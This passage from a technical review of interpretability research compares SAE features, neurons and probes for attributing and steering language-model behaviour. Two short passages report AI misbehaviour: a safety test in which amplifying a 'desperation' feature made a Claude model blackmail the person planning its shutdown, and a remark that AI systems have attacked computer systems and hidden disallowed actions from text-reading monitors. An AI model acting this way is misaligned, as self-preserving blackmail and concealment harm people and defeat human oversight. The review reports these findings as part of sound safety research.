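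They attribute the problem partly to feature splitting, since the pieces of a split concept can get very different scores. Adding features whose directions are close to those of the top-ranked ones raised average success rates in all 24 combinations of model, task and scoring rule, but mostly by less than two percentage points. They also found that top-ranked features tend to point the same way as a linear probe for the concept, and took this as a sign that the features can steer the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines that kind of inference. It starts with a probe direction that does change behaviour and examines whether the features closest to it are responsible for its effect. Guo and colleagues cite it among the studies in which activations predicted the effects of interventions poorly.

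### Why observed activations can't settle the matter

Let *h* be an activation, *M*(*h*) a score of the output, and *δ*(*h*) the change that an intervention makes to *h*. Averaging the gradient estimate from earlier over many prompts gives the intervention's attribution,

*α* = E[*δ*(*h*) · ∇*M*(*h*)].

A score based on association uses only the activations and outputs that natural prompts produce. Guo and colleagues show that such data generally do not determine *α*.

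In the smallest example, the two coordinates of *h* = (*x*₁, *x*₂) are always equal, and the output is *x*₂. Regressing the output on *x*₁ gives a slope of 1, so a probe that reads *x*₁ predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1. The real effect is 0, because the output doesn't depend on *x*₁. More data of the same kind wouldn't expose the mistake, because a network that outputs *x*₁ would produce exactly the same data, and there the effect would be 1. More generally, a network that outputs *x*₂ + *t*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) would produce the same data for any number *t*, and the effect would be *t*.

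The general argument works the same way. Take the differences between all pairs of observed activations, and let *ζ* be a vector at right angles to every one of them. If *h*₁ is one of the observed activations, the function

*M*′(*h*) = *M*(*h*) + *ζ* · (*h* − *h*₁)

has the same value as *M* on every observed activation. Every correlation, rank test and probe therefore gives the same result for both functions. But the attribution under *M*′ is *α* + *ζ* · *δ̄*, where *δ̄* is the average change that the intervention makes. Unless *δ̄* is itself a combination of the observed differences, a suitable *ζ* can make this any number, positive or negative.

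This result concerns only what the data imply without any knowledge of *M* that would rule out the alternatives. Someone who has the network can compute its gradients or run the intervention. How much the result matters also depends on how widely the activations vary. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group they tested on had more than 11 prompts, so the differences covered at most ten directions, and typically more than 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside them. They acknowledge that a larger sample would cover more directions.

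### Three sources of error

To compare association with intervention on one scale, Guo and colleagues use a simple probe. They read the activation along a feature's direction and regress the output on that reading, which gives a slope *β*. Multiplying *β* by the average change that an intervention makes to the reading gives the probe's predicted effect, *ρ*. They prove that the gap between this prediction and the attribution is exactly

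*ρ* − *α* = *S* + *C* − *E*.

*S*, the Stein residual, arises because the probe fits a slope across prompts, while the gradient measures how the output responds around each prompt. The two can differ when the output is a curved function of the activation. *C* is the omitted-variable term. Other parts of the activation vary with the part the probe reads, so the probe's slope includes their influence, even though the intervention does not change them. *E*, the edit–gradient covariance, arises when the size of the intervention's change is correlated with the output's sensitivity across prompts. It is zero for steering, which makes the same change on every prompt, but not for ablation, which removes whatever activation the feature has on each prompt.

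Guo and colleagues give an example of each. The actual effects in the last column follow directly from the functions.

| Activation | Output | Intervention | Probe's prediction *ρ* | Attribution *α* | Term responsible | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | *x*³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | *S* = −2 | 4 |
| two equal coordinates | *x*₂ | add 1 to *x*₁ | 1 | 0 | *C* = 1 | 0 |
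| 0 or 2, equally often | *x*²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | *E* = −½ | −½ |

In the second row, the probe's slope reflects a pattern in which both coordinates rise together, (1, 1), while the intervention changes only the first, (1, 0). The output depends only on the second coordinate, so the difference, (0, 1), accounts for the whole error. In the third row, the probe happens to be right and the attribution is twice the real effect, because attribution is only a first-order estimate and setting an activation of 2 to 0 is not a small change. The theorem explains how a probe differs from the attribution, so the attribution has to be tested separately against the real effect.

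### How large the gap is in language models

Guo and colleagues ran these tests on four models, each with an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. The eleven tasks included recalling capitals and birthplaces, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern from the prompt, and doing arithmetic. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and took measurements on 1,755 others. To choose the features, they used FDFI, a statistical method that scores the importance of features while allowing for correlations between them. The output score was the log-probability of the right answer.

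The first column of figures below is for steering by a fixed amount, where *β* and *α* both estimate the effect per unit of change. The other columns are for setting one feature to zero, and give the percentage of cases in which each method correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely.

| Model | Median size of *α* relative to *β* | Sign right, gradient | Sign right, probe |
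|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97 | 35 |

The probe typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Sampling noise could explain only part of this. If the coefficients had differed from the attributions only by noise, the median ratio would have been roughly 7 to 23%, and none of 20,000 simulations gave a ratio as low as the real one. The evidence about individual features is weaker, as the gap was statistically significant in 227 of the 756 feature-task pairs.

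The last column makes the probe look worse than it is. The probe gets the sign right less often than a coin toss would because it reads only the last token of the prompt. When the feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no effect, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong. They also fitted probes to activations averaged over all positions, which rarely have this problem. The sign still disagreed with that of the attribution in 16 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of average. So the choice of position explains many of the failures, but a better choice doesn't make the probe reliable.

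Attribution predicted the effect of gentle steering well, as expected of a gradient-based estimate. When the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, attribution was still closer to the real effect than the probe's coefficient for at least about 98% of features, but it was off by more than half its own size for 4 to 24% of them. At five times that step, it was off by this much for most of the features FDFI had selected.

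### Which features one would choose

Researchers usually use a correlation to rank features rather than to predict the size of an effect, so the comparison of rankings matters more in practice. Guo and colleagues counted how often each method ranked the feature with the largest steering response first across 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would succeed in about three of the 28.

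| Size of steering step | FDFI | Probe coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| Highest observed activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Five times the highest activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Among these candidates, neither FDFI's scores nor the probe's coefficients did better than chance. But FDFI had already narrowed thousands of features down to these candidates, and the table doesn't show that this first step was useless.

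In another comparison, they used each method to choose a set of up to ten features and ablated the set on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the probe's coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than the sets chosen by the difference in class averages in 24 combinations and by FDFI in 23, but the advantage over FDFI was not clear once the analysis allowed for variation between tasks. The comparison somewhat favoured attribution because its sets maximise the combined predicted effect, which favours features that push the answer in the same direction. The correlation rule ignores the sign, so it can select features that cancel one another out.

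In one example, the feature that FDFI ranked first affected the answer much less than the one it ranked 23rd. FDFI had selected 39 features for questions about countries and languages. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero raised this only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first ablation changed the activations four times as much, measured by length. The gradient predicted both effects closely. The 23rd feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer, so a search for features that *support* the answer might have missed it anyway. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to have done better on the task, so it illustrates the problem but isn't further evidence of it. On similar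 prompts about Lebanon and Italy, ablating the same feature raised the right answer's probability by only about one percentage point.

They note that attribution estimates the first-order effect of one specified intervention, which doesn't establish whether a feature is necessary, sufficient or the only mechanism behind a behaviour. They tested one layer per model and, for Llama, only 23 pairs of feature and task. Attribution can also underrate redundant components, as described earlier, so a low score doesn't rule a feature out. Still, their results are a good reason to compute attribution scores before choosing what to ablate.

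### Twenty-two candidates and one switch

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stricter selection would make association good enough for finding features that might make a model start translating when asked to. It used a method that Xinwei Wu and colleagues had tested with English prompts and English source texts. A feature had to be active in more than 60% of cases at a relevant position, such as just before the text to be translated, and be among the 50 most active features there. Ablating it also had to shift the model's hidden state in nearly the same direction each time, with one principal component accounting for at least 95% of the variation.

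Nguyen and colleagues also required each feature to pass in four settings, which used English, Chinese and Japanese in different roles. Two settings involved translating Chinese into Japanese, one with English instructions and one with no English. Twenty-two features passed in all four settings in Gemma 2, and 22 also did in Gemma 3. They then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, on 862 new examples and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality.

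In each model, one feature strongly affected translation. Doubling feature 5717 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points across the four settings, and ablating it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. Both effects appeared, with varying strength, in all 23 language combinations tested, which included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. The corresponding feature in Gemma 3 had the expected effects in 22 of the 23. Gemma 2's feature seems to control whether the model translates at all. On English-to-Chinese requests, amplifying the feature reduced the share of outputs not in Chinese from 36% to 22%, and ablating it raised the share to 53%. Amplifying it made little difference to summarisation or to finding names in a text.

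The other 21 features in each model mostly had effects that were small or changed sign between settings. The ablation step in the selection didn't prevent this, because it tested whether the internal change had a consistent direction, not whether it affected the translation.

"Only one" depends on the pattern Nguyen and colleagues were looking for, in which amplifying the feature helps and ablating it hurts, both by a fair amount. Ablating feature 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, several times the damage from ablating the switch, but the feature failed the test because amplifying it also lowered scores. Some part of the translation process evidently depends on it, even if it isn't a switch. Six other Gemma 3 features had the expected signs in all eight tests, with smaller effects. Nguyen and colleagues intervened on one feature at a time and note that the rest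 may contribute jointly, so their result can't show that starting a translation depends on one feature alone. It does show that recurrence is a poor guide to which features have a strong effect.

Checking features by hand doesn't guarantee that they drive the behaviour either. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that copying the last token's activation from a prompt that asks for English into one that asks for another language makes Gemma 3 answer in English. At the critical layers, this worked for 76 to 97% of outputs, and adding the average difference between the two kinds of activation worked about as well. They then selected features for the two languages, inspected the texts that activated them, and kept three to seven per layer. Ablating the features for the original language, adding those for English, or doing both left the share of English outputs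 at its normal 0 to 5%, and quadrupling the strength didn't help.

A likely reason is that the dictionary represents this difference poorly at the critical layers. The 50 top-ranked features could rebuild about half of the difference vector there, compared with 80% a little earlier in the network. Qian and Scherrer therefore limit the negative result to the dictionaries and selection procedure they used. They also found that 50 features could rebuild over 90% of the difference between closely related target languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, but intervening on them at the last token had no visible effect. Copying the *whole* activation at that position hardly changed the language either, so the problem was probably the position rather than the choice of features.

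### Selecting features by what they change

An alternative is to intervene on features first and choose among them afterwards. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input* features, which mainly track patterns in the text, from *output* features, which mainly promote certain tokens. They first use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The feature's input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on these tokens.

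For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and add to the feature ten times the highest feature activation on that prompt. They find the token from the list that now ranks highest in the prediction and compute

*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) *p*,

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* its probability and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in *P* that the intervention causes.

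Features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score. In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, high input scores tended to occur in the early layers and high output scores in the last third. One feature in layer 8 was active mostly on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with this feature did little until the steering was so strong that the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent sentences about hair. Someone choosing between the two by the texts that activate them would have picked the layer 8 feature.

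Filtering out features with low output scores roughly doubled the rate at which steered text contained the intended tokens. Part of that gain comes from how it was measured, because Arad and colleagues counted tokens from the same lists that the output score uses. On AxBench, a more independent test that scores whole responses, filtering raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The paper's reported improvement of two to three times is relative to AxBench's published results, which were lower than Arad and colleagues' own results without filtering.

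This is a sensible way to choose features for steering, but it is less suited to finding a mechanism, because many features in the middle layers had low scores of both kinds. These features may still matter a great deal if they influence later components, even without promoting recognisable tokens themselves. The test also activates a feature far more strongly than usual, on an unrelated prompt. It shows that the feature can push the output towards a word, but not that the model relies on the feature when it produces that word normally.

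Researchers at Anthropic have tried to predict a feature's effect from the later features it connects to. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate the MLP blocks. Both features respond to the word "green", promote green-related tokens and are active when a model is asked the colour of grass. Inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the first did not change it. The researchers ranked each feature's connections to later features by weight, adjusted for how often the two are active together. The first feature fed mainly into features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the second into features for naming colours. As a check, they asked the model for the hex value of green, and inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to the code for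 blue.

Goel and colleagues also assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in which only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the researchers scored the right feature's position from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Random ranking would average 0.5. With only the texts that activate each feature, the average was 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes gave 0.446, adding the downstream connections instead gave 0.381, and adding both gave 0.355. The connections contain some useful information, but ten groups is a small sample and the right feature often did not rank first. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

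The researchers had more success in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to take part. Only one of several features related to desperation had connections that suggested acting on desperation and not just discussing it. It was also the only one that made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers amplified it.

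## How SAE features compare with neurons and plain directions

Training an SAE for every layer of a model is worthwhile only if its features are better units than either the network's own neurons or directions trained for a particular property. Published comparisons seem to conflict, partly because researchers have used "neuron" to mean two different things.

### Circuits of SAE features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) traced circuits of SAE features in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They used separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at each layer. Each activation is exactly the sum of its SAE reconstruction and an error term, so they could redraw the model as a graph whose nodes are features and error terms at particular token positions.

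To find a circuit, they ran the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The score *m* is the difference in log-probability between the two verb forms. For each node, they estimated how much *m* would change if the node took its value from the other prompt. A single gradient underestimated this effect in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold, then filtered the connections between nodes similarly.

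They score a circuit *C* by its *faithfulness*,

*F*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅)],

where *m*(*M*) is the score of the whole model, *m*(*C*) the score with every node outside *C* set to its mean, and *m*(∅) the score with all nodes set to their means. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's full preference for the right verb. *Completeness* is the same ratio for everything outside the circuit, and here 0 is ideal, since the rest of the model should then have no preference left. The two measures are versions of the sufficiency and necessity tests described earlier.

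About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the preference. Using neurons instead of features, Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half of it. These figures cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because nodes in the early layers respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuit.

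The feature circuits also relied on error terms. An error term counts as one node but is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness that any circuit reached. Removing those of the attention and MLP blocks did less damage. The size of these effects doesn't measure what percentage of the behaviour passes through the errors, because a change to the residual stream also affects everything computed from it later. Ablating a few features eliminated the preference even with every error term left in place. The features were therefore necessary for choosing the verb, but far from sufficient without the errors.

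Bushnaq (2024) estimates in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The loss could be larger for a circuit that spans many layers, because it needs many SAEs at once. The estimate is only a rough guide, because the conversion to compute relies on extrapolated scaling curves and the SAEs are from 2024.

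The circuits can be informative. In sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", some features detect whether the main subject is singular, others detect where the clause about the teacher ends, and others promote the matching verb form. But to get circuits small enough to annotate by hand (86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma), Marks and colleagues had to accept a faithfulness of 0.21, which means the circuits account for about a fifth of the models' preference for the matching verb form.

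### Removing a shortcut from a classifier

The same study includes one of the better-known practical uses of SAE features, an editing method called SHIFT. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers on the two models' activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers traced the circuit behind each classifier's decisions, looked at the texts that activated each feature, and ablated the features that seemed irrelevant to profession, which were 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still ablated.

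The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst-group columns show the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst group, Pythia | Worst group, Gemma |
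|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
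| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels that separated gender from profession. This is good evidence that the ablated features affected the classifier's decisions. In Gemma, however, the concept bottleneck, a method that doesn't use SAEs, came fairly close. It restricts the classifier's input to how strongly an activation resembles each of a set of chosen concepts.

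The neurons did badly even though Marks and colleagues chose them using the balanced labels, which SHIFT didn't have. The team couldn't try choosing neurons by hand because they found almost none of them interpretable.

### Which coordinates count as neurons

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream and of an MLP block's output. The word usually means a hidden unit inside the block. The block mixes the values of its hidden units to produce its output, so the output's coordinates, like those of the residual stream, have no special status.

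Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the verb-agreement test on Llama-3.1-8B using hidden units instead of output coordinates. They found each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others. At comparable faithfulness and completeness, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Switching to hidden units closed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features. The high neuron counts in the earlier study therefore probably reflect its choice of coordinates more than how widely the network distributes the computation.

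To close the rest of the gap, Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method. Averaged gradients are noisy in deep networks and need several backward passes, ten in these experiments. They used RelP instead, which needs one. RelP runs the model normally and then freezes certain quantities at the values they had on that input: the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, the weights that attention heads give to each position, and the nonlinear part of each neuron's activation function. With these held constant, every step is linear except for one multiplication inside each neuron. Llama's neurons multiply two weighted sums of the input *x*, so a neuron's activation becomes

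*n* = *s* (*g* · *x*)(*u* · *x*),

where *s* is the frozen factor and *g* and *u* are the neuron's two sets of input weights. Multiplying the input by the gradient of a linear function gives back the function's value, but for this product it gives

*x* · ∇*n* = *s* (*g* · *x*)(*u* · *x*) + *s* (*u* · *x*)(*g* · *x*) = 2*n*.

Every path through an MLP block would therefore count twice, so RelP halves the gradient there. This keeps the total attribution the same from one layer to the next. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two prompts, multiplied by this modified gradient.

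Because RelP freezes the attention weights, its scores leave out any effect a neuron has by changing where a later head attends. Arora and colleagues used the frozen model only to rank neurons, though, and tested the resulting circuits by ablation in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, even though each neuron was counted separately at every token position. Arora and colleagues conclude that neuron circuits are as small as SAE circuits of equal faithfulness, which means roughly one neuron per feature. If anything, the comparison favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include an error term as a single node. In two Gemma-2 models, neurons also performed similarly to SAE features, and larger dictionaries made no significant difference. The main result also held when the attribution used single sentences instead of matched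 pairs.

These circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the attention heads keep running, so the result supports sufficiency only within the MLP blocks, as in the *an* experiment. A short list of neurons also doesn't guarantee a simple circuit diagram. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and pruned the connections between them, they still needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8.

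### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Subject-verb agreement is an easy target because it depends on one grammatical distinction. Arora and colleagues also tried a task with an intermediate step, finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had traced this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku using cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 such questions for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and kept every neuron whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total for the five most likely next tokens.

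For the question about Dallas, this gave 257 neurons. Of these, 23 were chosen for their especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written from the texts that activate each neuron. The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups as in the earlier study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the descriptions. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state.

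The match with the earlier groups is less striking than it looks, because the researchers selected fewer than a tenth of the neurons based on their descriptions, and knew which groups they hoped to find. They also chose the multiplier for each group, and a large negative multiplier can put a neuron in a state that ordinary text never produces. The result for a single neuron in layer 23 is more convincing. For most of the 50 questions, multiplying its activation by some number between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state. This shows that the neuron consistently influences the last step of the reasoning, but the steering tests don't show that the 23 neurons are sufficient for the answer.

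MLP neurons now seem a sensible place to start when tracing an unfamiliar behaviour in a model of this type. They need no second network and leave no error term, and if they are unreadable, SAE features remain available. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) and *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) make a broader case for studying neurons directly. Arora and colleagues are more cautious, noting that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

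### Locating a known variable

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well different units can isolate a variable the researcher already has in mind, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question.

Suppose the right answer is the second option in Question 1 and the fourth option in Question 2, and the two questions use different letters for their options. If some part of the network represents only the right answer's position, then copying that part from Question 2 into Question 1 should make the model give the letter of Question 1's fourth option. If the part represents the right answer's letter, the model should give the letter of Question 2's right answer. The benchmark counts how often the model's answer after a patch is the one the hypothesis predicts.

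Mueller and colleagues compared five choices of what to copy: the whole activation, a set of learned directions, coordinates of the activation, principal components, and SAE features. They learned the directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains them to produce the predicted answers. The coordinates, components and features are ready-made units, so they trained a mask, also on the predicted answers, to select among them. Because the same kind of training selected the units in these three cases, the comparison between them concerns the units more than the selection method.

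The table gives the percentage of predicted answers, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first four columns of figures are for Gemma-2-2B and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B. All patches were in the residual stream.

| What the patch copies | Answer position, science questions | Answer position, colour questions | Continent of a city | Country of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
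|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 (88) | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 57 (67) | 52 (66) |
| Selected coordinates | 63 (80) | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 50 (64) | 52 (64) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 51 (62) | 47 (61) |
| Selected SAE features | 54 (70) | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 48 (56) | 41 (60) |
| Whole activation | 43 (74) | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 49 (57) | 35 (46) |

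SAE features did better than plain coordinates only for continents, and only slightly. For the two city attributes, half of the tests required the answer to stay the same, so a patch that did nothing would score about 50%. Most of the scores for countries are barely higher than that. No method did well at finding a carried 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a variable for it, or may represent it nonlinearly.

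The coordinates here belong to the residual stream, so this comparison doesn't test MLP neurons. The SAEs' lower scores are more disappointing because these coordinates are such arbitrary units. DAS's lead is less surprising, since it was the only method whose directions could be fitted to the task. That fitting can also produce a direction that works through a dormant pathway, and a high benchmark score doesn't rule this out. Anyone who already knows the variable should probably try a supervised direction first and then check it with the tests described earlier.

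A second part of the benchmark ranks methods for finding circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. The score is how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. Lower is better, and random circuits score about 0.7. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, patching each connection individually scored 0.49, while estimates from averaged gradients scored 0.01 to 0.03. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow, but they also note that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of many at once. When Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the same benchmark with Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.08, the same as ordinary attribution patching, so its advantage for individual neurons doesn't carry over to larger components.

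### Detecting a property

SAE features might be better than raw activations as inputs to a probe, especially when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. If one or two features correspond to the property being probed, a probe that uses only a few features is less likely to learn an irrelevant pattern.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They trained each SAE probe, a logistic regression, on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines used the raw activations and included logistic regression and four other standard methods.

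If many SAEs are tried and only the best test result is reported, an SAE can look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the best method for each task using separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved the final test score. With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples or when one class was rare. Validation data are unreliable when labels are deliberately wrong, so for those experiments they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit.

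SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight tasks whose test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One feature identified English mentions of a living room with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the feature's AUC fell to 0.64. The feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

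Weak baselines can make SAE probes look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token of a text. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used every token, but fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes used every token too.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also published negative results for SAEs in 2025. Its probes on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when tested on unfamiliar data. A plain linear probe is therefore the better default for monitoring. Neither result is much evidence about mechanisms, because a probe on any kind of unit can succeed using information that the network never uses.

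### What the comparisons leave open for SAEs

The benchmark and the probing studies all start from a property that someone has already labelled, which suits supervised methods. Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that an SAE's dictionary is mainly meant to suggest concepts nobody thought to label.

Marks and colleagues automatically grouped passages from a large collection of text by how Pythia handled them, then traced a circuit for each of thousands of groups. In one group, the model was predicting the word "to", as in "asked to". The circuit for this seemingly single behaviour included two separate mechanisms. One feature promotes "to" after words that often take an infinitive, and another is active on the object of a verb or preposition, as in "Direct the user to". A researcher who trained a probe for this behaviour would have had no reason to distinguish the two. Marks and colleagues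 leave open how to evaluate such circuits at scale.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that separated the two classes fairly well responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found that they could have learned the same thing by running a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active. They still grant SAEs a theoretical advantage because an SAE probe splits into several features that can be examined separately, whereas an ordinary probe gives a single direction.

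This defence works against probes and DAS but less well against neurons, which also require no labels and can be described from the texts that activate them. It is less clear than it once seemed that SAE features are easier to understand than neurons. Crowdworkers in Marks and colleagues' study rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable, but the "neurons" they rated were again coordinates of the kind Arora and colleagues found to be a poor choice.

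A second defence is that a good dictionary may exist even if the one tested is bad. This is true, and it matters particularly because two training runs on the same data can produce quite different dictionaries. But the defence is hard to test because one can make it after any failure. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for signs of progress by comparing eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers describe their study as one data point, not a case against SAEs in general, and add that even a dictionary of the network's true features might improve probing only a little.

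### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and measures progress on tasks it can test today. They advise trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing more complex ones only when those fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

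One reader objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. This is some reason to continue basic research, but less reason to skip comparing a new tool with simple baselines.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team gave different reasons for a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team had focused on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how they interact, and now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what led to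 this. These reasons are about urgency and don't imply a judgment of SAEs. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson had called SAEs a valuable tool in a note on "turn-averaged" SAEs in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

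## Ranking neurons and keeping the top k

Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to account for verb agreement, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752. Researchers usually select neurons by scoring all of them and keeping the *k* highest. This method returns *k* neurons for any behaviour, even one that depends on thousands.

### Scoring, keeping and testing

The score can come from activations, from a probe or from gradients. Suppose a researcher is looking for neurons that respond to French. An activation score compares each neuron's average activation on French text with its average on other text:

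*s* = |mean on French text − mean on other text|.

For a probe score, researchers train one linear probe on all the neurons and rank the neurons by the size of their weights. They often add an L1 penalty on the weights, which makes most of them exactly zero. A gradient score is the attribution described earlier.

Activation and probe scores measure only association with a label, and they can rank neurons differently just because the neurons' activations differ in scale. A neuron with large activations tends to have a large difference in means but needs only a small probe weight, so it makes sense to put all neurons on the same scale before ranking them.

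Researchers can then test the *k* neurons in three ways. Training a new probe on those neurons alone tests whether the information is present. Removing them tests whether they are necessary, and removing everything else in a stated scope tests whether they are sufficient. A set can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

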